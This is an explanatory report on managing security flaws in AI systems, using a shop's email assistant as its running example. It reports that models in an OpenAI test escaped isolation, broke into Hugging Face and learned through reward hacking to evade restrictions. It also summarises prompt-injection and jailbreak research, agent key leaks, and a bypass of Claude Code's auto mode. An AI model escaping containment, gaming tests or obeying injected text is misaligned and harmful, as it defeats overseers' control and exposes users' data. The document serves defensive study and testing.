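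Other teams can still reduce the harm from each malicious email that a spam filter misses. They can open attachments in an isolated environment or require a second employee to approve large payments. These measures are worth having, but they don't stop spam from reaching the customer who bought the filter.

Isolation may also protect the wrong thing. If a recruiter has a separate model score each CV, an instruction hidden in one CV can't affect the other scores. But the applicant who hid it only wanted to raise their own score, and the instruction could still do that.

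Many systems contain a component of this kind, even if it isn't central to them. The shop's output filter, for example, is a learned component whose only job is to judge text. Like a spam filter, it needs an ML team to maintain it, and treating it as a finished security product would be a mistake. How robust a system's model needs to be therefore depends on how much harm a wrong judgement can cause despite the outer controls.

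### A failure that needed both kinds of remedy

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Some of the models escaped from their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to find the answers to the test, and no human attacker was involved.

In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever scored well. Some attempts had scored well by cheating, so the model that drove most of the incident had learned to look for ways around its restrictions. The test made this worse because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. Those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones the models discussed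 on a message board they had improvised.

The infrastructure was also at fault. The test machines had no direct internet access, but they shared an internal service that did, and the models found flaws in that service. On 5 July, security staff discovered that the service had been broken into. They took it offline, blocked the flaws they knew about and removed a shared password. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the models had found another way to the internet.

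This sequence is good evidence that repairing known flaws isn't enough when a capable model keeps looking for new ones. Relying on better training alone would also have been risky, because OpenAI couldn't be sure the training had removed the behaviour. The company therefore isolated the test machines more strictly, with two separate layers of network controls, and also changed its training to discourage unauthorized actions. It set thresholds for intervening when such behaviour appears during training.

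*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports another cause: an internal team had seen a model using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the July break-in didn't understand the significance of either. OpenAI concluded that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety incident and security incident. It is now specifying which teams must respond and who may stop a test.

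In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that models were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same kind of test when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products. This suggests that the surrounding system can make the same model much safer. However, these are OpenAI's own measurements, and even a large relative reduction can leave too many break-ins if a company runs enough tests.

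OpenAI also replayed the incident with its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the models had broken into Hugging Face. This was an easy test, because OpenAI already knew what to look for when it improved the monitors. A new incident in September is better evidence that the monitoring works. A model in training again escaped its isolation, reaching the internet through a configuration error. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

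In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. During training, when OpenAI knows less about how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once the model is in use and has wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on controls in the surrounding system. A company that buys a model is always at this later stage, so it should check that it has its own system controls.

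### Safety cases

When several teams each build part of a defence, somebody has to judge whether the parts together are enough. Safety-critical industries do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as an organized, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies write a safety case before they train an advanced model with reinforcement learning. The case would cover three subjects. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main recommendations:

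- For alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developers intend, companies should remove tasks that reward cheating and penalize models that try to exploit the test environment.
- For containment, they should have their own models attack the isolated environment and every service that a model in training could reach.
- For monitoring, they should detect harmful actions as they happen, pause the training run automatically, and keep records that nobody can alter.

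A change at one stage can weaken the defences at another. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI advised against showing this reasoning to the automated programs that score a model during training. If those programs penalized a model for writing about cheating, it might learn to cheat without writing about it. The training would look successful, and the monitors would miss the remaining cheating.

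Under the proposal, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The managers in charge of a run would be responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would stop automatically.

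OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought it would be a great improvement if companies carried it out in full. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, though its statement is weak evidence of how strictly it applies them.

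The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a customer can't use them to judge whether a finished product is safe. The shop would have to write its own safety case for the assistant, though a single page could be enough. Its main claim might be that nobody can use the assistant to read another customer's order. The developers would support this with the code that restricts lookups, the rule about reply addresses and the removal of outside links. They would also list their assumptions, such as that the sender check works and that the assistant keeps no memory between customers.

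The 6 per cent figure wouldn't appear in the argument for that claim, because the claim doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. It would appear in the argument about misleading replies, where the shop can't offer a guarantee. If the shop then adds refunds, the developers have to add a new claim about who can receive money, and the head of customer service can refuse to launch the feature until they can support that claim.

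## Testing whether a mitigation works

The shop's register contains two entries for the leak, and somebody has to decide when to close each one. The decision is easier for the missing limit on order lookups. The analyst emails the assistant from one test account asking for another account's order, confirms that the lookup returns nothing, and reads the code to make sure every request goes through the same check. If the code is correct, the shop can close the entry as fixed.

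Nobody can read a model this way, so the decision to close the entry for its tendency to follow hidden text depends on samples of its behaviour. Suppose the ML team moves the assistant to a newer version of the supplier's model and rewrites the standing instructions. The security team then sends 100 variations on the researcher's email to a test copy of the assistant that holds only invented orders. An attempt succeeds if the model requests somebody else's order, even though the new lookup code refuses to fetch it. None of the 100 attempts succeeds, and the ML team asks to close the entry.

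### What 100 clean attempts establish

The change very probably helped. If the model still followed the hidden text 6 per cent of the time, all 100 attempts would fail in only about one test in 500. Even if the original rate was 3 per cent, the low end of the range consistent with the researcher's figures, all 100 would fail in only about one test in 20.

Even if every attempted attack fails after the mitigation, the true success rate may not be zero. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. It equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, which is about 3 per cent for 100 attempts.

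| Clean attempts | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 200 attacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Over 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 87% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18% |

The shop needs about 300 attempts with no successful attack before it can claim a success rate below 1 per cent. Even if the true rate is 0.5 per cent, an attacker with 200 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

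The shop's teams might have agreed that hidden-text attacks must succeed in no more than 1 per cent of tests. That wording is too loose because one success in 100 attempts would satisfy it, even though the true rate could plausibly be almost 5 per cent. Requiring 300 attempts with no successes is stricter, but it would reject many good mitigations. A model with a true rate of 0.5 per cent would have only about a 22 per cent chance of passing. The teams could instead allow one success in 473 attempts, which would support the same claim that the true rate is below 1 per cent.

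They have to choose between these tests in advance. A model with a true rate of exactly 1 per cent passes the 300-attempt test about 5 per cent of the time. If the ML team tests ten small changes, none of which helps, the chance that at least one version passes is about 40 per cent.

### When repeated attempts are not independent

Results for Anthropic's models suggest that attack attempts in a real test are only partly independent. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives figures from a prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, which The Decoder describes. Attackers succeeded on a single attempt 0.5 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.2 per cent against Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 5.5 and 2.0 per cent of the time. If the attempts had been independent, those rates would have been about 7.2 and 3.0 per cent.

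Some attacks or situations probably favour the attacker much more than others, so retrying a bad one achieves little. An average success rate can therefore hide a very good attack. If 100 different emails have an average success rate of 1 per cent, each email may work once in 100 attempts, or one email may work every time and the rest never. In the second case, an attacker who finds that email can use it at will.

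The security team should send many different emails, repeat each one several times and record the results separately. Sending one email 300 times would give a good bound for that email but reveal almost nothing about any other.

### Defences that failed against adaptive attackers

Statistical bounds apply only to attacks like those in the sample. The shop's test emails were all variations on one researcher's idea, so the bound doesn't cover an attacker who writes in another language, spreads the instruction over several emails, or adjusts the text based on the assistant's replies. Sending another 10,000 variations would tighten the bound but not extend it to these attacks.

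*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, use instructions that draw the model's attention to the text it should trust. Attack success rates were as low as 1 per cent on a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive search raised them above 95 per cent for both. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injected instructions, rose from 2 to 96 per cent. Three of the four filters let through more than 90 per cent of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71 per cent.

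Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with over 500 participants. In a selected group of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in every case. A company that tests only with automated tools may therefore miss attacks that people can find, although few attackers have 500 people to help them.

The study tested whether the defences could be broken at all, so it gave the attackers ample computing power. In the tests of filters, the search also received the filter's confidence score. The shop's attackers would see only the assistant's replies and might give up much sooner. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters still stop some unsophisticated attacks. The results are no evidence against the shop's limit on order lookups, because all 12 defences were heuristic and the limit is not.

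There is strong evidence against closing the entry for the model's behaviour just because the mitigation passes a test on known attacks. The ML team's rewritten instructions are the same kind of defence as Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues point out that a test can't prove a defence is robust. At most, it can show that testers made a serious attempt to break the defence and failed.

### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

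A tester can get very different results by continuing the conversation, even without a long search. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report for the networking company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single-turn attacks (one prompt and one response) and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker can adapt over several exchanges. Success rates ranged from 2.19 to 64.91 per cent for single-turn attacks and from 7.89 to 88.30 per cent for multi-turn attacks.

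| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
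| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The other five models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, had multi-turn rates between 12 and 14 per cent. The single-turn figure for Opus 4.6 comes from SC Media's account of the study.

A buyer would rank GPT-5.4 far ahead of Nova 2 Lite on the single-turn rates but behind it on the multi-turn rates. The Nova results show that a longer conversation doesn't always favour the attacker. But conversation length alone can't explain the difference between the two kinds of test, because Conley and Chang used a different set of requests for each.

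The multi-turn rates are also less precise than they would be if every attack were independent. Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks in about 97 conversations. For GPT-5.4, 466 independent attacks would give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the margin could approach 9 points. Even a 9-point margin is too small to explain the rise from under 3 to almost 25 per cent.

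Conley and Chang tested the models without the standing instructions and filters of a finished product, and they deliberately included difficult prompts, so the shop can't use their figures to estimate its own leak rate. But it can learn from their design by testing whole email threads in which the attacker responds to the assistant's answers.

Two testers can also get different results for the same model. VentureBeat reports that another company, Promptfoo, measured a jailbreak success rate of 4.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 at baseline and 78.5 per cent in multi-turn scenarios. Cisco's single-turn rate was almost the same, but its multi-turn rate was less than a third of Promptfoo's. An attack success rate in a register is therefore hard to interpret unless the entry also records who attacked the model, how, and with how many attempts.

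### A result of zero for Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming assistant. In its auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the assistant's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a test Anthropic commissioned found a 0.00 per cent attack success rate for Opus 5 in this mode. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reports that an independent researcher later reached 60 to 80 per cent on a small sample.

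The commissioned test consisted of 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound would be about 0.4 per cent. If repeats of a scenario always had the same result, the test would effectively contain only 72 attempts, and the bound would be about 4 per cent. Neither bound covers an attack designed for the product under test. The scenarios were new to Opus 5, but their attacks were optimized against an older model, Opus 4.7.

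The researcher, Johann Rehberger, tried three variants five times each, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, and said the results were not comprehensive. Five attempts can't distinguish a 60 per cent success rate from an 80 per cent one, but they are enough to show that the rate for this attack was well above zero. Willison (2026) accepted a reader's objection that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. Rehberger's results are therefore compatible with those of the commissioned test, which measured resistance to a particular set of prompt injections. A user who took that test as a measure of the product's overall security would have been misled.

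### Rules for closing the entry

Before the test, the shop's teams should agree on a threshold, the number of attempts, the kinds of attack and what counts as a success. Conley and Chang suggest, among other rules, holding a release for review if the success rate for any of the most effective kinds of attack rises by more than 3 percentage points. They chose 3 because it is larger than the biggest margin of error in their single-turn results, 2.11 points. But that margin is for all 2,006 prompts per model. For a kind of attack with only 100 prompts and a success rate of about 38 per cent, the margin is more than 9 points, so a 3-point rise could easily be chance. A company should check that its test is large enough to detect the change before adopting such a rule.

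Someone other than the builder of a mitigation should test whether it works. Builders should still attack their own work, since they often know where it is weak, but they also have a reason to stop early. The independent tester needs a full description of the mitigation, because otherwise the test may only measure how long the design stays secret.

Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, is a good model. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks on auto mode, which Anthropic used to improve its classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on a separate set. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Because Anthropic had never seen the second set, the retest suggests that the improvement extends beyond the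 examples Anthropic had worked on. Apollo found the new misses because it also retested attacks that the old version had caught.

The tester must also check how the test decides which attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues warn that models used as graders can make mistakes and attacks can fool them, so they verified their successful attacks by hand. The shop can avoid most of this problem by using ordinary code to search the log for requests for another customer's order. For outcomes that only a person or a model can judge, such as a misleading promise, staff should read a sample of the replies, including some that the grader passed.

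Controls that rely on people need testing too. The shop's fallback is to have staff approve every reply, but they may approve a leak without noticing it. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request for approval with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of them rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for replacing manual approval, so the figures may not apply to the shop's staff. The shop can test its own staff by occasionally adding a fake leak to the replies they review.

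The shop should repeat the test after every model update and every change of settings. A newer version isn't necessarily more resistant: in Cisco's study, both kinds of attack succeeded more often against Opus 4.6 than against Opus 4.5. A change of settings can matter even more. Turning on reasoning cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.30 to 43.47 per cent. Software can rerun the known attacks each time, while a person looks for new ones before major changes and at least once in each period of risk acceptance.

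If the model passes, the shop should mark the entry "mitigated, not fixed" in the register, because the weakness remains. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, like David C, accepts that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Rehberger says Anthropic described auto mode to him as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, "not a security guarantee". The shop should also add to the entry the new test's result and upper bound, the tester's name, the date of the next test and a link to the signed risk acceptance.

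A separate status for mitigated flaws also removes an incentive to call them fixed. If managers judge a team by its number of overdue tickets, a ticket that can never be closed will make the team look bad every month. Managers should count a mitigated ticket as overdue only if somebody has missed a test or let the risk acceptance expire.

### Which team's methods to use

The ML team's usual methods are well suited to measuring the success rate, since its members know how to set a sample size and calculate a margin of error. The team still needs its established test on everyday emails, because an assistant that refused every request would pass any test of resistance to attack.

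Security practice is better suited to choosing the attacks and interpreting any that succeed. A penetration tester looks for the worst input rather than a representative one, and a single repeatable success shows that a defence can fail. The security team should therefore decide which attacks to try and whether a result reopens the entry, while the ML team calculates how much confidence to place in the defence when no attack succeeds.

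Suppose the assistant has passed a test of 300 emails, each sent ten times. An outsider then reports a new email that works in 4 of 10 attempts. Adding it to the test would raise the average success rate from zero to 0.13 per cent, well below the agreed limit. The security team should still reopen the entry that day, because an attacker can keep sending that email.

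## Dividing responsibility between suppliers, builders and customers

When a flaw's possible owners work for different companies, no one company can use an internal responsibility table to settle who has to act. The shop's security team can reopen the entry for the model's behaviour as soon as someone reports a new attack, but only the supplier can retrain the model. The head of customer service can set deadlines for the shop's own teams, but not for another company.

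### Who could prevent the loss most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally put a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, even if nobody behaved badly. His aim was to minimize the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. The party that bears the loss will pay for prevention whenever it costs less than the expected loss.

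Suppose the leak costs the shop's customers £20,000 a year in fraud and wasted time. The developers can close this route by limiting order lookups to the sender's own account, for a one-off £4,000. The supplier could spend £2 million on training that halves the number of successful injections. The customers could telephone instead of writing, but if 50,000 of them each lost ten minutes a year, that would waste more than 8,000 hours. On these figures, the shop can prevent the leak most cheaply.

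The supplier may still be able to address the weakness in the model most cheaply. If 10,000 businesses with similar losses run assistants on the model, the training costs £200 per business and saves each of them £10,000 a year until they restrict their own lookups. Even if attackers adapted and undid nine-tenths of that benefit, each business would still save £1,000 a year. The training would also reduce misleading replies caused by hidden text, which access checks cannot prevent. The principle can therefore assign work on the same report to two companies, provided that each can prevent a different part of the loss.

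| Party | What it can change | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The model's training, its built-in safeguards, and the warnings it gives to businesses | The records and tools that each business connects to the model |
| Shop | Order lookups, reply addresses, monitoring, and whether to use a model at all | The model's training |
| Customer | What they write, and whether they buy from the shop | The assistant's instructions and permissions |

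Who is legally liable at the outset matters a great deal because suppliers, builders and customers often can't negotiate a different arrangement. Ronald Coase showed in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would agree on the cheapest prevention whoever was legally liable. But a small shop usually has to accept a large supplier's standard terms, and the shop's customers have no contract with the supplier.

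### Who pays when a defence fails

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that security often fails because the people able to protect a system don't bear the losses when it fails. In his best-known example, American banks that disputed a customer's complaint about a cash-machine withdrawal had to prove the customer wrong, while British customers in practice had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. British banks became careless and suffered a wave of fraud, even though they spent more on security than American banks.

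The shop's customers are in a similar position to the British bank customers. Someone whose address leaks through the assistant doesn't see the reply that contained it and has no access to the logs. If a burglar or fraudster later uses the address, the customer will probably never connect the crime to the leak. The shop would then avoid most of the cost of a leak that it could have prevented for £4,000.

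The supplier has even less reason to act if its terms exclude liability for what a business connects to the model. It may lose sales if the model obeys hidden text, but only if buyers can find out. Calabresi's principle therefore depends on information as well as money, because a party that doesn't know about a flaw can't prevent the loss, even if the remedy would cost little.

### The expected shift from vendors to users

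In *Securing AI*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Hoffman (2022) predicted that responsibility for mitigation and repair would shift from vendors towards users, by which they mainly meant the organizations that run a system and their security teams. The shop is a user of the supplier's model in this sense, and its customers are even further removed from the supplier.

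Their main reason was that vendors often have no good fix to offer. In one competition to make image classifiers resist altered inputs, the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79 to 62 per cent, and altered inputs still fooled it more than half the time, even though its makers had trained it on more than a billion extra images. Retraining can also cost too much. OpenAI found a bug affecting GPT-3, its large language model at the time, but decided that the bug didn't justify spending an estimated $4.6 million to correct the data and retrain the model. A defence against one attack may even make another easier. A classifier that gets better at finding hidden tanks, for example, may also be more likely to detect tanks that aren't there.

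Lohn and Hoffman compared such models to software that its maker no longer supports. Britain's National Health Service was badly exposed to the WannaCry attack in 2017 because it still relied on Windows XP, for which no patch was available. An organization that keeps using such software accepts the risk. The comparison is imperfect because the health service could in principle have upgraded Windows, but a shop that changes its model supplier will probably get another model that follows hidden text.

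The brief predicts where the work will go but doesn't show that it should go there. By Calabresi's principle, shifting work to users makes sense only for defences they can build more cheaply than vendors can. The shop can build defences for order lookups more cheaply than its supplier can. But it can't inspect the model's training, and it may not learn that the supplier has changed the model or received a report of a new attack.

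Lohn and Hoffman noted that disclosure rules mostly aimed to inform vendors. They recommended informing users too, so that the people accepting a risk could understand it. They also expected organizations to need larger security teams and better risk assessments, which would be hard for an organization with only one analyst.

They also recommended that researchers publish more working demonstrations of attacks, since a security team can't find a weakness in a model by scanning for a version number. They considered this fairly safe because attacks on models were brittle and rarely worked well outside the laboratory. That judgement now looks wrong for language models with tools, since some of the 2026 demonstrations needed only text that an outsider could post, and worked against products in ordinary use.

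### Agents connected to GitHub

GitHub is a service where programmers store code and outsiders can often propose changes or leave comments. Companies can connect AI agents that review the proposals or carry out routine programming tasks. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how Aonan Guan, a security engineer, and researchers from Johns Hopkins University got three such agents to reveal secret keys. An outsider's text in a proposal, report or comment was enough to redirect the agents from Anthropic and Google. The attack on the agent from GitHub, which Microsoft owns, also required somebody to assign the agent the task.

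All three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic paid a bounty of $100, GitHub $500 and Google $1,337. Anthropic rated its flaw critical and raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 when it paid. But The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier. Guan said he knew that some users had pinned their systems to a vulnerable version, and without an advisory they might never find out.

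Less is known about the companies' side of the dispute. Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of them answered her questions. Anthropic had changed its documentation to warn that the tool wasn't hardened against prompt injection and should review only trusted proposals. It recommended a setting that requires approval before the tool runs on any outside contributor's work. GitHub initially called the flaw a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. It later classified the flaw as a known architectural limitation and told the researchers that their work had started useful internal discussions.

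Anthropic's warning protects a team that reads it and has someone available to approve outside work, but it is less help to a team that installed the tool before the warning appeared. The people who lose the keys are mostly the vendors' customers, so this is the arrangement Anderson warned about. The small bounties show that paying a researcher costs a vendor much less than redesigning a product, but they are a poor guide to how serious the vendors thought the flaws were.

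The fixes that Guan described to SecurityWeek were narrow. Google added protective instructions to the model's prompt but left the agent's tools unchanged. Anthropic blocked one tool instead of allowing only those a code review needs. Guan thought the attack would still work on Anthropic's product with different wording, but he hadn't attempted a complete bypass. He advised treating an agent like an employee and giving it only the access its job requires. The vendor can do this once in the default settings; otherwise, each customer has to work out which tools are safe to remove.

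### What changed by August

The vendors responded differently to a later set of findings. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that the security firm Novee found critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which the companies were running with default settings on their own GitHub projects. Novee blamed the software around the models, which controls their tools and permissions.

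Anthropic released several patches and assigned CVE-2026-54316. Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and changed which inputs its agent trusts when it runs unattended, even though this could break customers' existing set-ups. OpenAI separated the stages of its own automated process and documented one instruction file as an untrusted input, but left customers to repair their own systems. Novee warned that other organizations with a similar process might remain exposed.

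The August patches fixed different flaws from the ones Guan found, so they don't show that the vendors could have fixed his as easily. Like Microsoft's patches for Copilot, they blocked particular routes of attack without fixing the underlying weakness in the model.

*Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became able to assign CVE identifiers for its own products on 28 July. This may have made the August identifier easier to issue, but it doesn't explain the earlier silence, because The Next Web had already reported three identifiers for another Anthropic product in April. The new status gives Anthropic more control over the public record of its own flaws, so customers still need a way to challenge a refusal to assign an identifier.

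### An ordinary flaw in Cursor

A dispute over Cursor, a code editor with AI features, suggests that the difficulty of repairing models doesn't fully explain these disagreements. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* (2026) describes a flaw in the Windows version that involved no model. Opening a project that contained a certain kind of malicious program could make Cursor run the program without asking the user.

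Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, says it reported the flaw on 15 December 2025 and followed up several times. Cursor's head of security eventually explained that an automated process had failed, and invited Mindgard into the company's private bounty programme. The programme closed the new report as merely informative and out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne, the platform that runs the programme, reproduced the flaw and confirmed that Cursor had received the details. Mindgard says it heard nothing more and published its findings on 14 July 2026, when the flaw was still present in the latest version it had tested.

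This is Mindgard's account, and the only explanations it attributes to Cursor are the failed process and the report's classification. It is also not entirely consistent about how many versions Cursor released in the meantime, giving more than 197 in one place and more than 70 in another. The sequence of events is still specific enough for Cursor to dispute if it is wrong.

Cursor could plainly prevent harm from this flaw with the least effort. Mindgard advised individual users to open untrusted projects only in an isolated environment. It says Cursor has more than a million daily users. If a tenth of them spent an extra minute a day on this precaution, together they would spend about 1,700 hours a day. A programmer would probably need only a few days to change which programs the editor runs. A flaw in an AI product can therefore go unfixed for months even when the fix is conventional and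 it is obvious who should make it.

### A report that OpenAI closed as a duplicate

ChatGPT can summarize a web page that a user is reading. Permiso's *ChatGPhish* (2026) describes how text planted in a page could make the summary end with a false security notice containing a link chosen by the attacker. ChatGPT could also load an image from the attacker's server, which revealed the user's internet address and when they read the summary. The notice appeared inside ChatGPT, with nothing to indicate that it came from the page.

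Permiso, a security company, sent OpenAI its first report on 29 April. OpenAI replied the next day that it couldn't reproduce the problem from the details supplied. On 1 May Permiso sent a revised report with screenshots and clearer steps. OpenAI's programme classified it as not applicable, then as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso asked for further discussion on 7 May and published on 29 May. Expert Insights asked OpenAI for comment but had no response when it published *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026).

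OpenAI's first answer may well have been fair. A report that overstates its case takes longer to assess, and Permiso later dropped from its report's title a claim that the flaw let an attacker run code in ChatGPT's web page. Permiso also added reproduction steps only after OpenAI had answered.

The other two answers are harder to interpret. "Not applicable" suggests that OpenAI owed no repair, while "duplicate" means only that somebody else had reported the issue first. OpenAI could have been working on a repair at the time, but neither Permiso nor the users who might click on a false notice could tell. A duplicate reply would be more useful if the vendor stated whether it had accepted the original report and when it expected to act on it.

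### When "expected behaviour" is a fair answer

Vendors often call a reported flaw expected behaviour, a known limitation or outside the scope of their vulnerability reporting programme. This can be true without settling who is responsible. For example, a language model can be expected to follow some hidden instructions, but that doesn't explain why an agent that reads strangers' comments has access to secret keys.

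The answer is fair if the vendor can't remove the danger at a reasonable cost, and if users learned of the limitation before relying on the product and have a practical way to protect themselves. Microsoft used a different test when it closed the Copilot reports in January, based on whether anyone besides the requester could be harmed. In Guan's and Permiso's cases, an outsider could harm somebody else.

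| Vendor's answer | What the vendor could change | What users could do | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub: a known architectural limitation | The agent's tools and its access to keys | Restrict the agent, if they knew about the danger | Explains the cause but not the lack of a notice |
| Anthropic: use only on trusted proposals | The tools that the agent has by default | Require approval for outsiders' work | Reasonable for new users who read it, weak for existing ones |
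| Cursor: informative and out of scope | Which programs the editor runs | Isolate every untrusted project | Unjustified, if Mindgard's account is right |
| OpenAI: not applicable, then a duplicate | How ChatGPT shows links and images from a page | Distrust every notice in a summary | Incomplete without the status of the original report |

The same test applies to the shop. If it told the researcher that language models sometimes obey hidden text, the explanation would be accurate, but the shop's own developers could still stop the leak. The supplier would be more justified in giving the shop this explanation if it had warned the shop before the shop connected the model to its orders.

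### Proposals for reporting other flaws

All the researchers in these disputes depended on the vendor to decide what counted as a flaw. Under the coordinated flaw disclosure that Cattell and Ghosh proposed, reports would instead be judged against a card that the vendor publishes for the whole system. The card could exclude known problems that the vendor won't resolve within about a year, but it would also contain measurable promises. For example, the maker of a malware detector might promise each large customer a false-positive rate of 0.001 and a false-negative rate of 0.1. Someone who found a higher rate could report a broken promise, even without an attack.

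The reporter submits inputs with the outputs that the system should not have produced. If the vendor rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to the independent adjudicators. After a repair, software would keep rerunning the examples to catch the flaw if it returned in a later version of the model.

System cards could also divide responsibility between companies. A supplier might state in its card that its model has no protection against injected text, while a shop using that model might promise in its own card that its assistant never shows one customer another's orders. If injected text then caused the assistant to leak an order, the leak would violate only the shop's card, and the shop couldn't reject a report of it by blaming the model.

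The weakness is that vendors write their own cards. Cattell and Ghosh give "prompt injections are out of scope" as an example of an acceptable exclusion for an unprotected model, but a vendor could copy that exclusion into the card for an agent that holds its customers' keys. Cattell and Ghosh acknowledge that such cards have no common standard, and some outside body would need to set minimum promises for each kind of product. An appeal also may not get a flaw fixed. HackerOne's review got Mindgard's report reopened, but by Mindgard's account it didn't get the flaw repaired.

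*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI systems, covering safety and other harms as well as security. It also asks suppliers to run broad disclosure programmes and to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. Because an attack that works on one supplier's model often works on others, the paper proposes a coordination centre that would pass each report to every company that might need it.

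Guan's findings illustrate the need for such a centre. He reported the flaw in Anthropic's agent in October 2025, then worked with colleagues to check the other two products and report to each company separately. He expected the same pattern to affect agents that handle email and workplace messages. A centre could also have alerted the makers of those products, and perhaps businesses like the shop that build their own agents.

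Wider circulation also increases the chance that details reach an attacker before the slowest company has a defence. The centre could reduce this risk by telling businesses which conditions make them vulnerable and which restrictions are recommended, and sharing the working attack only with companies that need it to test a repair. The centre would still need funding and the suppliers' cooperation, and neither proposal gives anyone the power to order a repair.

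### What the codes and laws require

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) comes closest to dividing responsibility in the shop's case. It has 13 principles, and each provision under them applies to specified parties. Developers create or adapt a model or system, and system operators deploy one in their own organization. The supplier is a developer, and the shop is both developer and system operator of the assistant.

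Under the code, developers and operators should give an AI system only the permissions it needs and publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports. Developers should provide security updates where possible and tell operators about them. If developers find a threat they can't resolve, they should tell operators, who should then inform end-users. This last provision deals directly with prompt injection, which a supplier may be unable to fix.

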